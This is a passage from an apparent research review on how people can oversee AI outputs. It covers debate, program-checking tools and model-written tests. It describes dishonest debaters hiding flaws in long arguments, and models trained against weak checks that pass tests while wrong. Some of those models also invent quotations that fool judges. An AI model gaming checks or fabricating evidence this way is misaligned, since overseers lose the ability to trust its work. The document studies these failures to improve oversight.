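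Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers but don't find them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has such factors can pick a number *X* and claim separately that there is no factor below *X* and that there is no factor above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without finding a factor.

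There is a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks some statement *A* that neither side can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true, and then asserts two things:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these two assertions is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition is not met. The debater can now defend each assertion in the same way with a new unsettled statement, which gives four assertions, only one of them false. The number of assertions doubles each round, so after five rounds there are 32, and a judge who checks one at random has a 3% chance of picking the false one.

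The honest debater can only say that each step in the false argument has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases, because every step they check in the correct argument holds up, and so does almost every step in the false one.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could build arguments like this for all the physics questions they were studying. The honest arguments were also long, and two had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single step to side with the honest debater. So the problem arises in ordinary language as well as in cryptography. It is less clear how often the problem would mislead people, because Barnes and Christiano give examples rather than success rates and did not systematically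 test whether other experts could find the flaws.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. A model could split a question into subquestions it can't answer, and the person may be unable to tell this split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

### Prover-estimator debate

Barnes and Christiano had no solution, but they concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to check in full, or so robust that overturning it would take many errors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea of robustness with a version of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the error.

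1. One model, the *prover*, answers a question, and a second model, the *estimator*, says how likely the answer is to be right.
2. The prover splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. The prover gains points if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover said, and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction.

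The prover can also gain points along the way if the estimator's probabilities for the parts are inconsistent with its probability for the whole.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers 20 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator can give each subclaim a 95% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only five percentage points, and the prover now gains almost nothing by hiding the error.

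The paper compares this to code review. A reviewer who suspects a bug but can't find it may assign low probabilities to the programmer's claims. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to show that the code works, even if no single test is conclusive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can, on average, compete with a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computation. But an honest prover can win only if its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability *ρ* if doubts of at most *ε* about each subclaim lead to a doubt of at most *ρε* about the conclusion, however the doubts are correlated.

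For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the claim would take flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. If an argument needs all 20 of its steps to be right, *ρ* is 20. A 5% chance of error in each step could then make the argument certain to fail, because exactly one step might be wrong every time, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one.

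If the only arguments the prover can find are unstable, the method rejects them even when they are correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it rules out many long chains of reasoning, including mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts, leaving the rest to debate.

The result depends on other assumptions as well:

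- The prover must know the right answer to every subclaim it uses.
- Each split must have only a few parts. With *q* subclaims, the bound on the estimator's computation grows with *q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten.
- The people who judge the final subclaims must judge them correctly. Systematic human errors remain an open problem.
- Training must actually produce an estimator that responds well to the prover's strategy.

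The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. A version dated July 2026 corrects the error. The paper reports no experiments on people or models, so its theory gives a reason to think obfuscation can be overcome but doesn't show that people can use the method.

### Parts that still need judgement

All of these remedies depend on people being able to recognise correct answers to the smallest parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* casts doubt on this for cases where AI agents research whether a new AI system is *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). People would have to use the results to decide whether to deploy the system, but experts may disagree about how much weight to give even a single experiment.

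People disagree even about simple questions. In Ought's film-review experiment, judges who saw the same claim and the same few quotations often gave very different probabilities. They also leaned towards accepting claims, which voting would not correct. The average judgement was above 50% for most steps, including most of those that the experts considered false.

Even correct judgements about the parts may not be enough, because someone has to combine them. Suppose ten papers each suggest that the new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if the papers all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all mislead is at least 5%, even though nobody has misjudged any single paper.

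*Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that such correlations will be common. The agents that write the papers may share weights and training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the field may share methods. Comparing papers two at a time can miss the problem, because a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two are correlated.

Prover-estimator debate deals with part of this. An estimator with a 20% doubt about each of the ten papers may still have a 20% doubt about the conclusion, since all ten might be wrong together. This avoids false confidence, but if the papers are independent, it ignores the added evidence from the other nine. It also doesn't show how strong the correlations are.

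The paper suggests borrowing methods from safety engineering, where analysts draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another. Another option is to have an agent pick a few key papers, which leaves less to combine but requires people to trust the agent's choice. The paper also proposes an experiment in which non-experts would judge questions that experts can already answer and whose parts are correlated in complicated ways. Researchers could then measure how much each method of splitting and recombining improves the non-experts' verdicts.

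## How can someone judge a program without reading it?

People can judge a program by running it and looking at its output. This may take no programming knowledge, as with the tiny database of the two Alices, whereas someone who checks a program part by part still has to understand the parts.

It is hard to find a database that reveals the mistake and is small enough to read. Zhong and colleagues built a four-step method for this called APEL (from "active programming by examples").

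1. A language model writes many candidate queries for the same request.
2. An algorithm searches for a small database on which the likeliest candidates give different outputs.
3. A person sees the request, the database and the outputs, but not the queries, and picks the output that answers the request. They can also pick "none of the above".
4. The algorithm raises the probability of the queries that gave the chosen output and lowers the probability of the others. If it is still unsure, it goes back to step 2.

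Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, wrote 4,000 candidate queries for each request. Many did the same thing in different words, so the researchers ran them on 1,000 random databases and grouped queries that always gave the same output. They kept the 16 most common groups and used each group's share of the queries as its starting probability.

### How much one answer counts

People make mistakes, so APEL doesn't discard a query after one unfavourable answer. It updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem:

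*p*<sub>*t*</sub>(*s*) ∝ *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*s*) · *p*(*r*<sub>*t*</sub> | *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*(*i*<sub>*t*</sub>))

Here *s* is a candidate query, *i*<sub>*t*</sub> is the database in question *t*, and *s*(*i*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the query's output on that database. The last factor is the probability that person *a*<sub>*t*</sub> would pick output *r*<sub>*t*</sub> if *s* were the correct query. The sign ∝ means the algorithm rescales the results to add up to 1.

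Suppose the only two candidates are the faulty query, which matches first names and starts with a probability of 0.6, and a correct query, which matches students and starts with 0.4. On the database with the two Alices, the faulty query returns "Alice" and the correct one returns an empty list. Zhong and colleagues at first assumed that a person knows the right answer with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random. A random pick between the two outputs is right half the time, so the person picks the right output with probability 0.7 + 0.3 / 2 = 0.85 and the wrong one with probability 0.15.

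If the person picks the empty list, the two candidates get these weights:

- correct query: 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34
- faulty query: 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09

The probability of the correct query is now 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.09), or about 0.79. If a second person independently picks the empty list too, it rises to about 0.96.

The method can also recover from a mistake. If the first person had picked "Alice", the probability of the correct query would have fallen to about 0.11. One right answer from someone else would bring it back to 0.4, and another would raise it to 0.79. But this only works if people's mistakes are independent. If two people both assume that a first name identifies a student, the probability of the faulty query rises to 0.98, and nothing prompts the algorithm to consult anyone else.

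### Finding a revealing database

If no two students share a first name, both queries return the same list, and the person's answer says nothing about which query is right. APEL therefore scores each database by its *expected information gain*:

IG(*i*<sub>*t*</sub>) = H(*p*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) − E[H(*p*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

H is the entropy, −Σ *p*(*s*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*s*), which measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when one query is certain to be right and 1 when two queries are equally likely. E is the average over the answers the person might give, weighted by how likely each answer is.

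In the example, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits before the question. There is a 43% chance that the person picks the empty list, which leaves 0.74 bits, and a 57% chance that they pick "Alice", which leaves 0.49 bits. On average, 0.59 bits remain, so the expected gain from showing the two Alices is 0.38 bits. If the person never made mistakes, one answer would remove all the uncertainty, and the gain would be 0.97 bits.

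Zhong and colleagues find a good database with a procedure they call "fuzz-then-drop". The algorithm first generates many large random databases and keeps the most informative one. It then repeatedly removes a random 5% of the records. If a removal loses information, the algorithm tries up to 20 different removals and keeps the best. It runs the whole search three times and picks the most informative database with at most 30 records, or the smallest one if several are tied. Finally, it removes tables and columns that none of the candidates use.

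A big random database will probably contain two students with the same first name, say, Alice, one with only a cat and the other with only a dog. Nearly all the other students can be removed without making the question less informative, leaving little more than the two Alices.

Random databases can also confuse people, as one that put the United States in Asia did, so APEL copies values from a real sample database where possible. It also avoids repeated values in a column if the sample has none. This rule could hide the kind of case that matters here, because if all the first names in the sample are different, APEL will create two Alices only if it can't find another informative database. If the candidates also disagree about something else, it may ask about that instead, and it asks each person at most three questions per request.

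Searching for one database can take several minutes, and preparing the questions for 240 requests took about 100 hours of processor time.

### Eleven people who could not program

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had no computer science degree and had never used the query language. After watching a 12-minute video, the students worked on 240 requests from the dataset that contains the cat-and-dog query. On average, 2.5 students worked on each request, and each answered about two questions about it, using databases of about 8 records.

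The researchers then compared the top-ranked query with the gold label. The dataset divides its requests into four difficulty levels.

| Source of the query | All | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's most frequent query | 59% | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% |
| APEL with one non-programmer | 67% | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| APEL with all answers pooled | 75% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% |
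| Database experts' original labels | 75% | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% |
| Any of Codex's 16 candidates | 88% | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% |

The last row shows the highest accuracy that perfect answers could have achieved, since none of the candidates was correct for 12% of the requests. In a simulation with perfect answers on a larger set of requests, APEL got 91% correct out of a possible 94%.

The participants picked the right output only 72% of the time, but the method still worked fairly well because it combined several people's answers with Codex's initial guesses. For the pooled result, the researchers also replaced the fixed probability of 0.7 with an estimate for each person and each subject area. They made these estimates without the gold labels, by trusting people more if they tended to agree with the other participants and with Codex. This is sensible if errors are independent, but it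 would also reward people for sharing a misconception.

The tie with the experts is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used APEL to revise the gold labels. Two of them answered APEL's questions for all 240 requests and reviewed the experts' query wherever its output differed from their answer. They corrected 61 labels this way, and the experts' score of 75% is the share of labels they left unchanged. A mistake that APEL's databases did not reveal would still count as correct.

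As safeguards, the researchers kept the original label if a request was ambiguous, wrote down a reason for each correction, and got the endorsement of the dataset's corresponding author. Many of the corrections also seem clearly right. For "Who is the youngest person?", the experts' query returned a single name even if several people tied for youngest. Another query was supposed to list the number of concerts for each singer but left out singers with none. Such mistakes are easy to spot in a small output, even for someone who would overlook them in the code.

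The corrections probably lowered Codex's score too, because its prompts contained other queries from the same dataset and it may have copied some of the experts' habits. Still, the non-programmers improved on Codex by 16 percentage points overall. They gained the most on the medium and hard requests (15 and 30 points), where they also outscored the experts.

The participants' complaints point to some limits of judging outputs. Even a database with few records isn't always easy to work with, as one question required adding 170,115 and 50,456. Another request was to count Kyle's friends, but the database contained two students called Kyle, and a rater can't tell from the outputs which one somebody else meant. Some participants also found the work so boring that they wouldn't want to do it again.

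Zhong and colleagues did not train a model on the resulting labels, so they don't know whether labels from non-programmers would be good enough for training, or cheaper than labels from experts. They also tested people only on database queries. The same approach could work for other kinds of program if an algorithm can find inputs that are both revealing and easy to understand, but such inputs are much harder to find for a program that controls a website, for example.

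### Approving and rejecting tests

The person who wants a program usually knows what they meant it to do. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists. A tool then suggests a test in which the function should return [2, 2] for the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. The user rejects it because they want each shared element only once. The tool can now discard every candidate program that returns [2, 2] for those lists.

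This tool, TiCoder, first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), at about the same time as APEL but without a human study. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues later tested it with programmers in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

TiCoder differs from APEL in where the inputs come from. A language model writes the tests as well as the candidate programs, so there is no need for a special search algorithm. TiCoder runs every test on every program and first shows the user the test with the highest score:

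score = min(programs that pass, programs that fail) / max(programs that pass, programs that fail)

The score is 1 if half of the programs pass the test, because either answer from the user eliminates half of them. It is 0 if all of them pass, because approving the test would eliminate nothing. The score has the same purpose as expected information gain, but it weights every program equally and doesn't account for user error.

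Fakhoury and colleagues asked 15 programmers from industry and academia to judge five suggested programs for each of three small tasks. GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs for each task, and the fifth was correct. Participants had to say whether any of the five was correct and, if so, which one. They used a different tool for each task. One tool only showed the programs. With another, participants first approved or rejected two tests, and with the other, they first supplied the right output for two inputs.

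| | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load, from 0 to 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |

Approving or rejecting tests more than doubled the share of correct verdicts. Supplying outputs also increased it, but not by a statistically significant amount. The differences in time were not significant either. People reported a significantly lower mental load with both methods.

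Each person used each tool only once, so the jump from 40% to 84% amounts to six or seven more correct verdicts out of about 15. The tests may have helped people understand the task, but the jump may also have come from a shorter list, because the tests removed one or two faulty programs before people judged the rest. A shorter list wouldn't help much if people were guessing, since their chance of being right would rise from 17% to 25% at most. But it could help a lot if the tests removed the faulty programs that people were most likely to think correct. The researchers had also chosen tests that were sure to catch at least one faulty program, and real tests might catch none.

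The participants could read and run the programs, and they needed to do so to choose among the ones that were left. The study therefore shows that judging behaviour can help programmers who also look at the code. The evidence that judging behaviour can replace reading the code comes from APEL.

One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], the right answer is 0. Everyone approved 0 when TiCoder suggested it, but half of the people who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. A suggested output can remind people of a detail they would have missed, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had suggested it.

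A mistake like this does more harm in TiCoder than in APEL, because TiCoder discards programs outright. If a user rejects a correct test, TiCoder removes every correct program from the list, and later answers can't restore them. TiCoder lets users mark a test as undefined, and the researchers think users also need a way to skip tests they are unsure about.

In a larger evaluation with simulated users who never made mistakes, GPT-4 Turbo's first program was correct for 69.8% of the tasks in one benchmark. This rose to 80.7% after the user approved or rejected one test, and 83.1% after five. Most of the gain came from the first answer, as one would expect if the most revealing test comes first. As with APEL, the candidates limited the result, since the model's 100 attempts included a correct program for only 86.9% of the tasks.

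### Questions about rules instead of examples

An answer about one database settles only what a program should do with that database. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called Socrates that asks about a whole class of inputs at once. For the cat-and-dog request, it might ask, "If one student has a cat and another student with the same first name has a dog, should the list include that name?" The user doesn't have to search a database for the detail that matters.

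Socrates first looks for a condition under which many of the candidate programs behave differently, such as two students sharing a name. It then sorts the programs into at most four groups according to what they do under that condition, and a language model puts the options into plain English. A good question eliminates many programs whatever the user answers. The researchers measure this as

1 − (size of the largest group) / (number of candidates).

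If 12 programs fall into groups of 5, 4 and 3, any answer eliminates at least 7 of them, so the question's value is 7/12. Ideally, the tool would ask the question with the highest value after a penalty for complicated wording. In practice, it chooses the condition first and then the options, because searching for both at once would take too long.

In one test domain, photo editing, a user might want to blur every face except her own and give one edited photo as an example. Other programs might also fit that photo, such as one that blurs everyone who isn't smiling. Older methods might have the user label every face in a crowded picture. Socrates instead describes an imaginary photo of three people, and the user says which of them should stay unblurred. People answered these questions 38% more accurately than labeling questions. Socrates found the intended program in every task, while older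 methods failed on up to 36% of them.

For database queries, the system in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) uses the same criterion as APEL to choose the most informative question about what the user meant.

### Can people tell a right test from a wrong one?

With all of these methods, people judge a program's behaviour instead of its code, which may also be difficult. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true when the program reaches it, for example that a list contains no repeats. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English made no difference overall.

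This result is worrying for any method that relies on people to reject bad tests. It is also much worse than the result in Fakhoury and colleagues' study, where everyone rejected a test that would have accepted "Hello_world" as two lowercase words. A single input and output may be easier to judge than a general statement in code, though people did well on the questions in Socrates, which are also general. Socrates puts its questions in plain English and shows the alternatives side by side, so users can see what they would be ruling out. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters.

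People may not look at the tests either. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) had 14 programmers add features to a website for managing conference papers. The programmers used an ordinary coding agent for one task and a tool called Aporia for the other. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether authors should know who reviewed their paper, and turns every decision into a set of tests. Afterwards, the programmers described from memory what their program did. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described did not match the program, compared with 12.1% for the ordinary agent.

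The tests themselves may not have helped much. Eleven of the 14 participants said that they didn't always engage with them, and one called them a way for the agent to check its own work. With both tools, people mainly checked the program by trying out the website. This is also a way to judge the program by its behaviour, but the person has to choose the inputs. One participant was sure that outsiders could see nothing, but the program let them open the papers' PDF files, which a well-chosen test would have shown immediately.

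*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates code into structured English for the user to check, partly because tests cover only some of a program's behaviour. The translation mostly follows fixed rules, so that the English doesn't omit or obscure what the code does. A language model then highlights lines that may conflict with the request and generates questions about them for the user.

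The researchers first examined about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two experienced programmers judged that more than 80% of the bugs were visible in the English description. Nearly half of these occurred because the request had left something open, such as whether the program should report an error or return a default value. A user can settle such questions without knowing how to code. But the two programmers could see the failed tests and error messages, and a user who doesn't know that there is a bug would surely find fewer.

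Yuan and colleagues also compared their tool with TiCoder and two other methods in a study with eight people, half of whom had little programming experience. Participants rated the tool as more helpful for finding problems and less laborious than TiCoder, although it slowed them down on short tasks. Only two people tried each method on each task, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method leads to more correct programs. The tasks included trading strategies from finance papers, where even an expert may struggle to say what output a given input should produce.

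It is also unclear how often people notice a wrong query when nobody shows them a database that exposes the error. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) names this as the main question its user study could not answer. It proposes an experiment that would insert queries that run normally but return the wrong result, and count how many of them users catch before accepting the answer.

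## What do tests miss, and can a model learn to pass them while being wrong?

A test shows how a program behaves on one input, and the program may still fail on others. Suppose a bug appears on 1% of inputs and test inputs are picked at random. Each test has a 99% chance of missing the bug, so *n* independent tests all miss it with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. Five tests all miss it 95% of the time, and 300 tests all miss it 5% of the time.

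| Inputs that show the bug | Chance that 5 tests miss it | Chance that 300 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59% | almost zero | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 97% | about 30,000 |

People who judge a program by hand run very few tests. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, they wrote an average of 2.4 per program. With so few tests, the choice of inputs matters far more than their number, so APEL searches for a revealing database instead of showing people a random one.

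Random inputs can also all be of the wrong kind. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The fix requested in a bug report was to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The test only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 wrong solutions without the conversion passed. Trying more text passwords would not have helped, but one numeric password should have exposed the mistake.

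Developers often measure *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. High coverage is a weak safeguard, because a test on almost any database will run every line of the cat-and-dog query, but only a few databases will contain two students who share a first name. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) studied bugs in software libraries for language models. In 41.73% of cases, existing tests had run the function that contained the bug, but not in the situation that triggers it. In another 25.90%, the tests had run every faulty line and still missed the bug because they did not check for the right result.

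### Who knows the right output?

In software engineering, an *oracle* is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. The *oracle problem* is that many programs lack an oracle that is both reliable and easy to use. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) describes this as a major bottleneck in automated testing that matters more as non-experts rely on AI-written code.

In the example with the two Alices, the person is the oracle, who supplies the expected output. If a model writes the test instead, it could work out the expected output from the request, or it could run the query and copy the result. If it copies the result, it records "Alice" as the expected output, so the faulty query passes the test and a corrected query fails it.

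Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They put small faults into the new code from 145 past changes to three open-source Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then gave a model the old code and the faulty new code and had it write tests for the change. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests *enforced* the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the rest gave the same result on the faulty and the correct code.

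Even 2.4% is better than a developer would usually get, because tools that write such tests normally keep only tests that the current code passes, and a test that faulty code passes cannot reveal the fault. The tests that revealed faults in this study were ones the model had tried and failed to make pass, so an ordinary tool would have discarded them.

After several later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still passed only on the faulty code. A developer who fixes the fault will see a test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong. The faults were artificial, so the rates for real bugs could be quite different.

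One remedy is to hide the code from the model, so that it has to rely on the request. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* tried this with five models and ten real bugs. The models' expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. But the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the faulty version with the fixed one, so it described exactly the behaviour that had gone wrong, more precisely than most users would.

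A test can also check only part of the request, or require something the request didn't. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, give the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test may check that the result is sorted without checking that the original list is unchanged. Another test may require a particular order for two items that tie, and so reject a program that meets the request. OpenAI found a similar problem in a coding benchmark, where the prompt's example had one leading space but the hidden tests expected two, so a model that followed the prompt would fail.

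### How good are model-written tests?

To catch a fault, a test has to *trigger* it, with an input on which the program goes wrong, and *detect* it, by expecting the right output. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured the two separately. Five models wrote programs for tasks from four benchmarks, and the researchers selected about 6,000 faults that were hard to trigger. Sets of model-written tests triggered 32% to 39% of these faults but detected only 1% to 2%. Nearly all the triggered faults went undetected because the tests' expected outputs did not expose them.

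Writing the expected outputs from the task description, without seeing the program, improved fault detection by only about 6.6% on average. The researchers had excluded more than half of the faults they collected because almost any test would trigger them, so the tests look worse here than they would on a typical mix of faults. But a judge is most likely to need help with the hard faults that remained.

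These numbers can be read as encouraging, because models seem to be much better at finding revealing inputs than at giving the right outputs, and a person can sometimes supply the outputs, as in APEL.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favorable result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for 29 real bugs in open-source Python projects, and they caught 20 (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5 (17.2%). A test counted as catching a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one.

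But the model had a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, whereas developers had written the existing tests before the bug appeared or without it in mind. The human tests were also at a disadvantage because developers usually fix a bug that their tests catch straight away before it becomes part of the project's history, so a collection drawn from that history leaves out most of the bugs those tests caught. Vathana and colleagues say that the model's advantage disappears without information about the bug. Their result is a good reason to have a model write a test for a bug that someone has just fixed, so that it doesn't come back, but someone judging a new program has no patch to show the model.

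The study also confirms that coverage is a poor measure of quality. Across a wider set of 52 tasks, the human tests ran 84.8% of the lines of code and the model's tests 88.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

When models write tests from the code alone, the tests tend to run but check little. In *VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026), three coding tools built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tests for 15 student projects. Weak checks and missing edge cases were more common than errors that stopped the tests from running. Tests for a login system, for example, might confirm that a function returns something but never try a wrong password. The scores call for some caution because the tools graded each other's tests. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) found similar trouble in older models. Failed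 checks made up 64% of the errors in tests by GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3. The tests were for a benchmark's reference solutions, so most of these checks presumably expected the wrong result.

### What counts as a test for prose?

A person can't run an essay on different inputs as they can a program, so the nearest thing to a test is a question about the text with a known answer. To test a summary of a novel, someone could ask who inherits the house and check whether the summary and the novel give the same answer. A rubric item such as "warns against taking the two drugs together" works in much the same way, with "yes" as the expected answer.

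Questions like these can catch definite mistakes and omissions. But ten questions about a summary cover only ten facts, so they can miss an invented event. A text can also satisfy a rubric item and still be wrong, for instance if it warns against the two drugs but gives a false reason. Some qualities are hard to turn into items with known answers, such as whether a conclusion follows from the evidence or whether a summary gives a subplot too much space.

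The oracle problem is often worse for prose. As *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains, checking an output can take as much work as producing it. To check a summary of a novel, someone may have to read the novel. Researchers can avoid this by changing a detail in a correct text, such as a date, because they then know what is wrong with it. This helps them measure how well judges find errors, but it doesn't help anyone check a text whose errors are unknown.

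### How training made wrong answers more convincing

Gaps in a set of tests matter more when a model trains on the results. Wen and colleagues studied this with two tasks.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

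In the programming task, a model solved contest problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program on them.

The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning, without telling the judges which version they were seeing. For question answering, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of task. The other, more general one was trained on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.

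For programming, the researchers did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the judges' habits. People in the pilot study mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so the model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest tests, meaning the two that programs from the untrained version passed most often. This crude rule predicted the judges' verdicts quite well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one judge and another, and 0.49 between the judges and the full set of tests.

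| | Programming | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that judges approved | +14.3 points | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False positives, before → after | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

After training, judges approved more answers, but the answers were hardly any more likely to be correct. With the specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. The researchers calculated false-positive rates only on problems that both versions of the model had got wrong, so that the rates could be compared. The false-positive rate therefore rose because the later wrong answers were more convincing, not just because there were more of them.

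The judges were still careful after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But wrong programs, which had typically failed a judge's first test before training, could now pass all of a judge's three to five tests. The model had never seen these tests, but they presumably resembled the simple ones it had trained on.

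The programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, and its structure was clear enough for a judge to see that it had left out a condition. The trained model's program passed 32.6%. The judge struggled to follow it, wrote three tests instead, saw it pass all three and was misled. Training had made the program harder to check part by part, so the judge had to rely on the kind of test that the model had learned to pass.

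The trained model also avoided mistakes that people tend to look for, such as reading past the end of a list. In question answering, it got better at inventing evidence. In one case, it made up quotations containing economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the judge cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model only for passing *all* the tests, its programs became more correct and the false-positive rate rose much less than under the earlier reward. The judges had no help from a model in any of these experiments, so the study doesn't show whether help such as critiques would have kept them from being misled. Saunders and colleagues had earlier tried critiques on deliberately misleading answers.

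### Was the experiment a fair test of RLHF?

Wen and colleagues presented their results as an unintended effect of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code that the question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage during training, which they estimate was not enough to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given any of the passage. The question-answering model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score arguments on how convincing they sounded.

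Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before it answered. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the new prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original set-up accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but that did not happen here. So the result seems to depend on details that have little to do with human judges. However, Chandna and colleagues used no human judges, so they could not check whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

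The original researchers replied that they had deliberately used a flawed reward to simulate imperfect supervision, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They added that many developers shorten long inputs to save computing power, and that a hurried rater can't check a long article either.

This reply is weak for question answering. A rater with three minutes and the passage is much better able to judge an answer than a reward model without the passage. Hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer does not simulate a flaw in supervision. The results show what can happen when training rewards persuasion and the model cannot find out the truth, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes.

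The reply works better for programming. A reward based on two simple tests is weak, but it's about as weak as the judges, and the experiment was about flaws that people share with the reward. The set-up also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Its limit of 384 tokens per program may have pushed the model towards dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability. The critics did not repeat this experiment, though, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. With only ten judges, the increase in wrong verdicts was also barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

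Both models had just seven billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether the problem would be better or worse in a stronger model. A stronger model has less need to mislead people because it solves more problems correctly, but its errors may be harder to find. The programming experiment is still decent evidence that training on the kind of checks people use makes the remaining errors harder for those people to catch. The size of the effect in a current system is unknown.

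### Coding agents that game their tests

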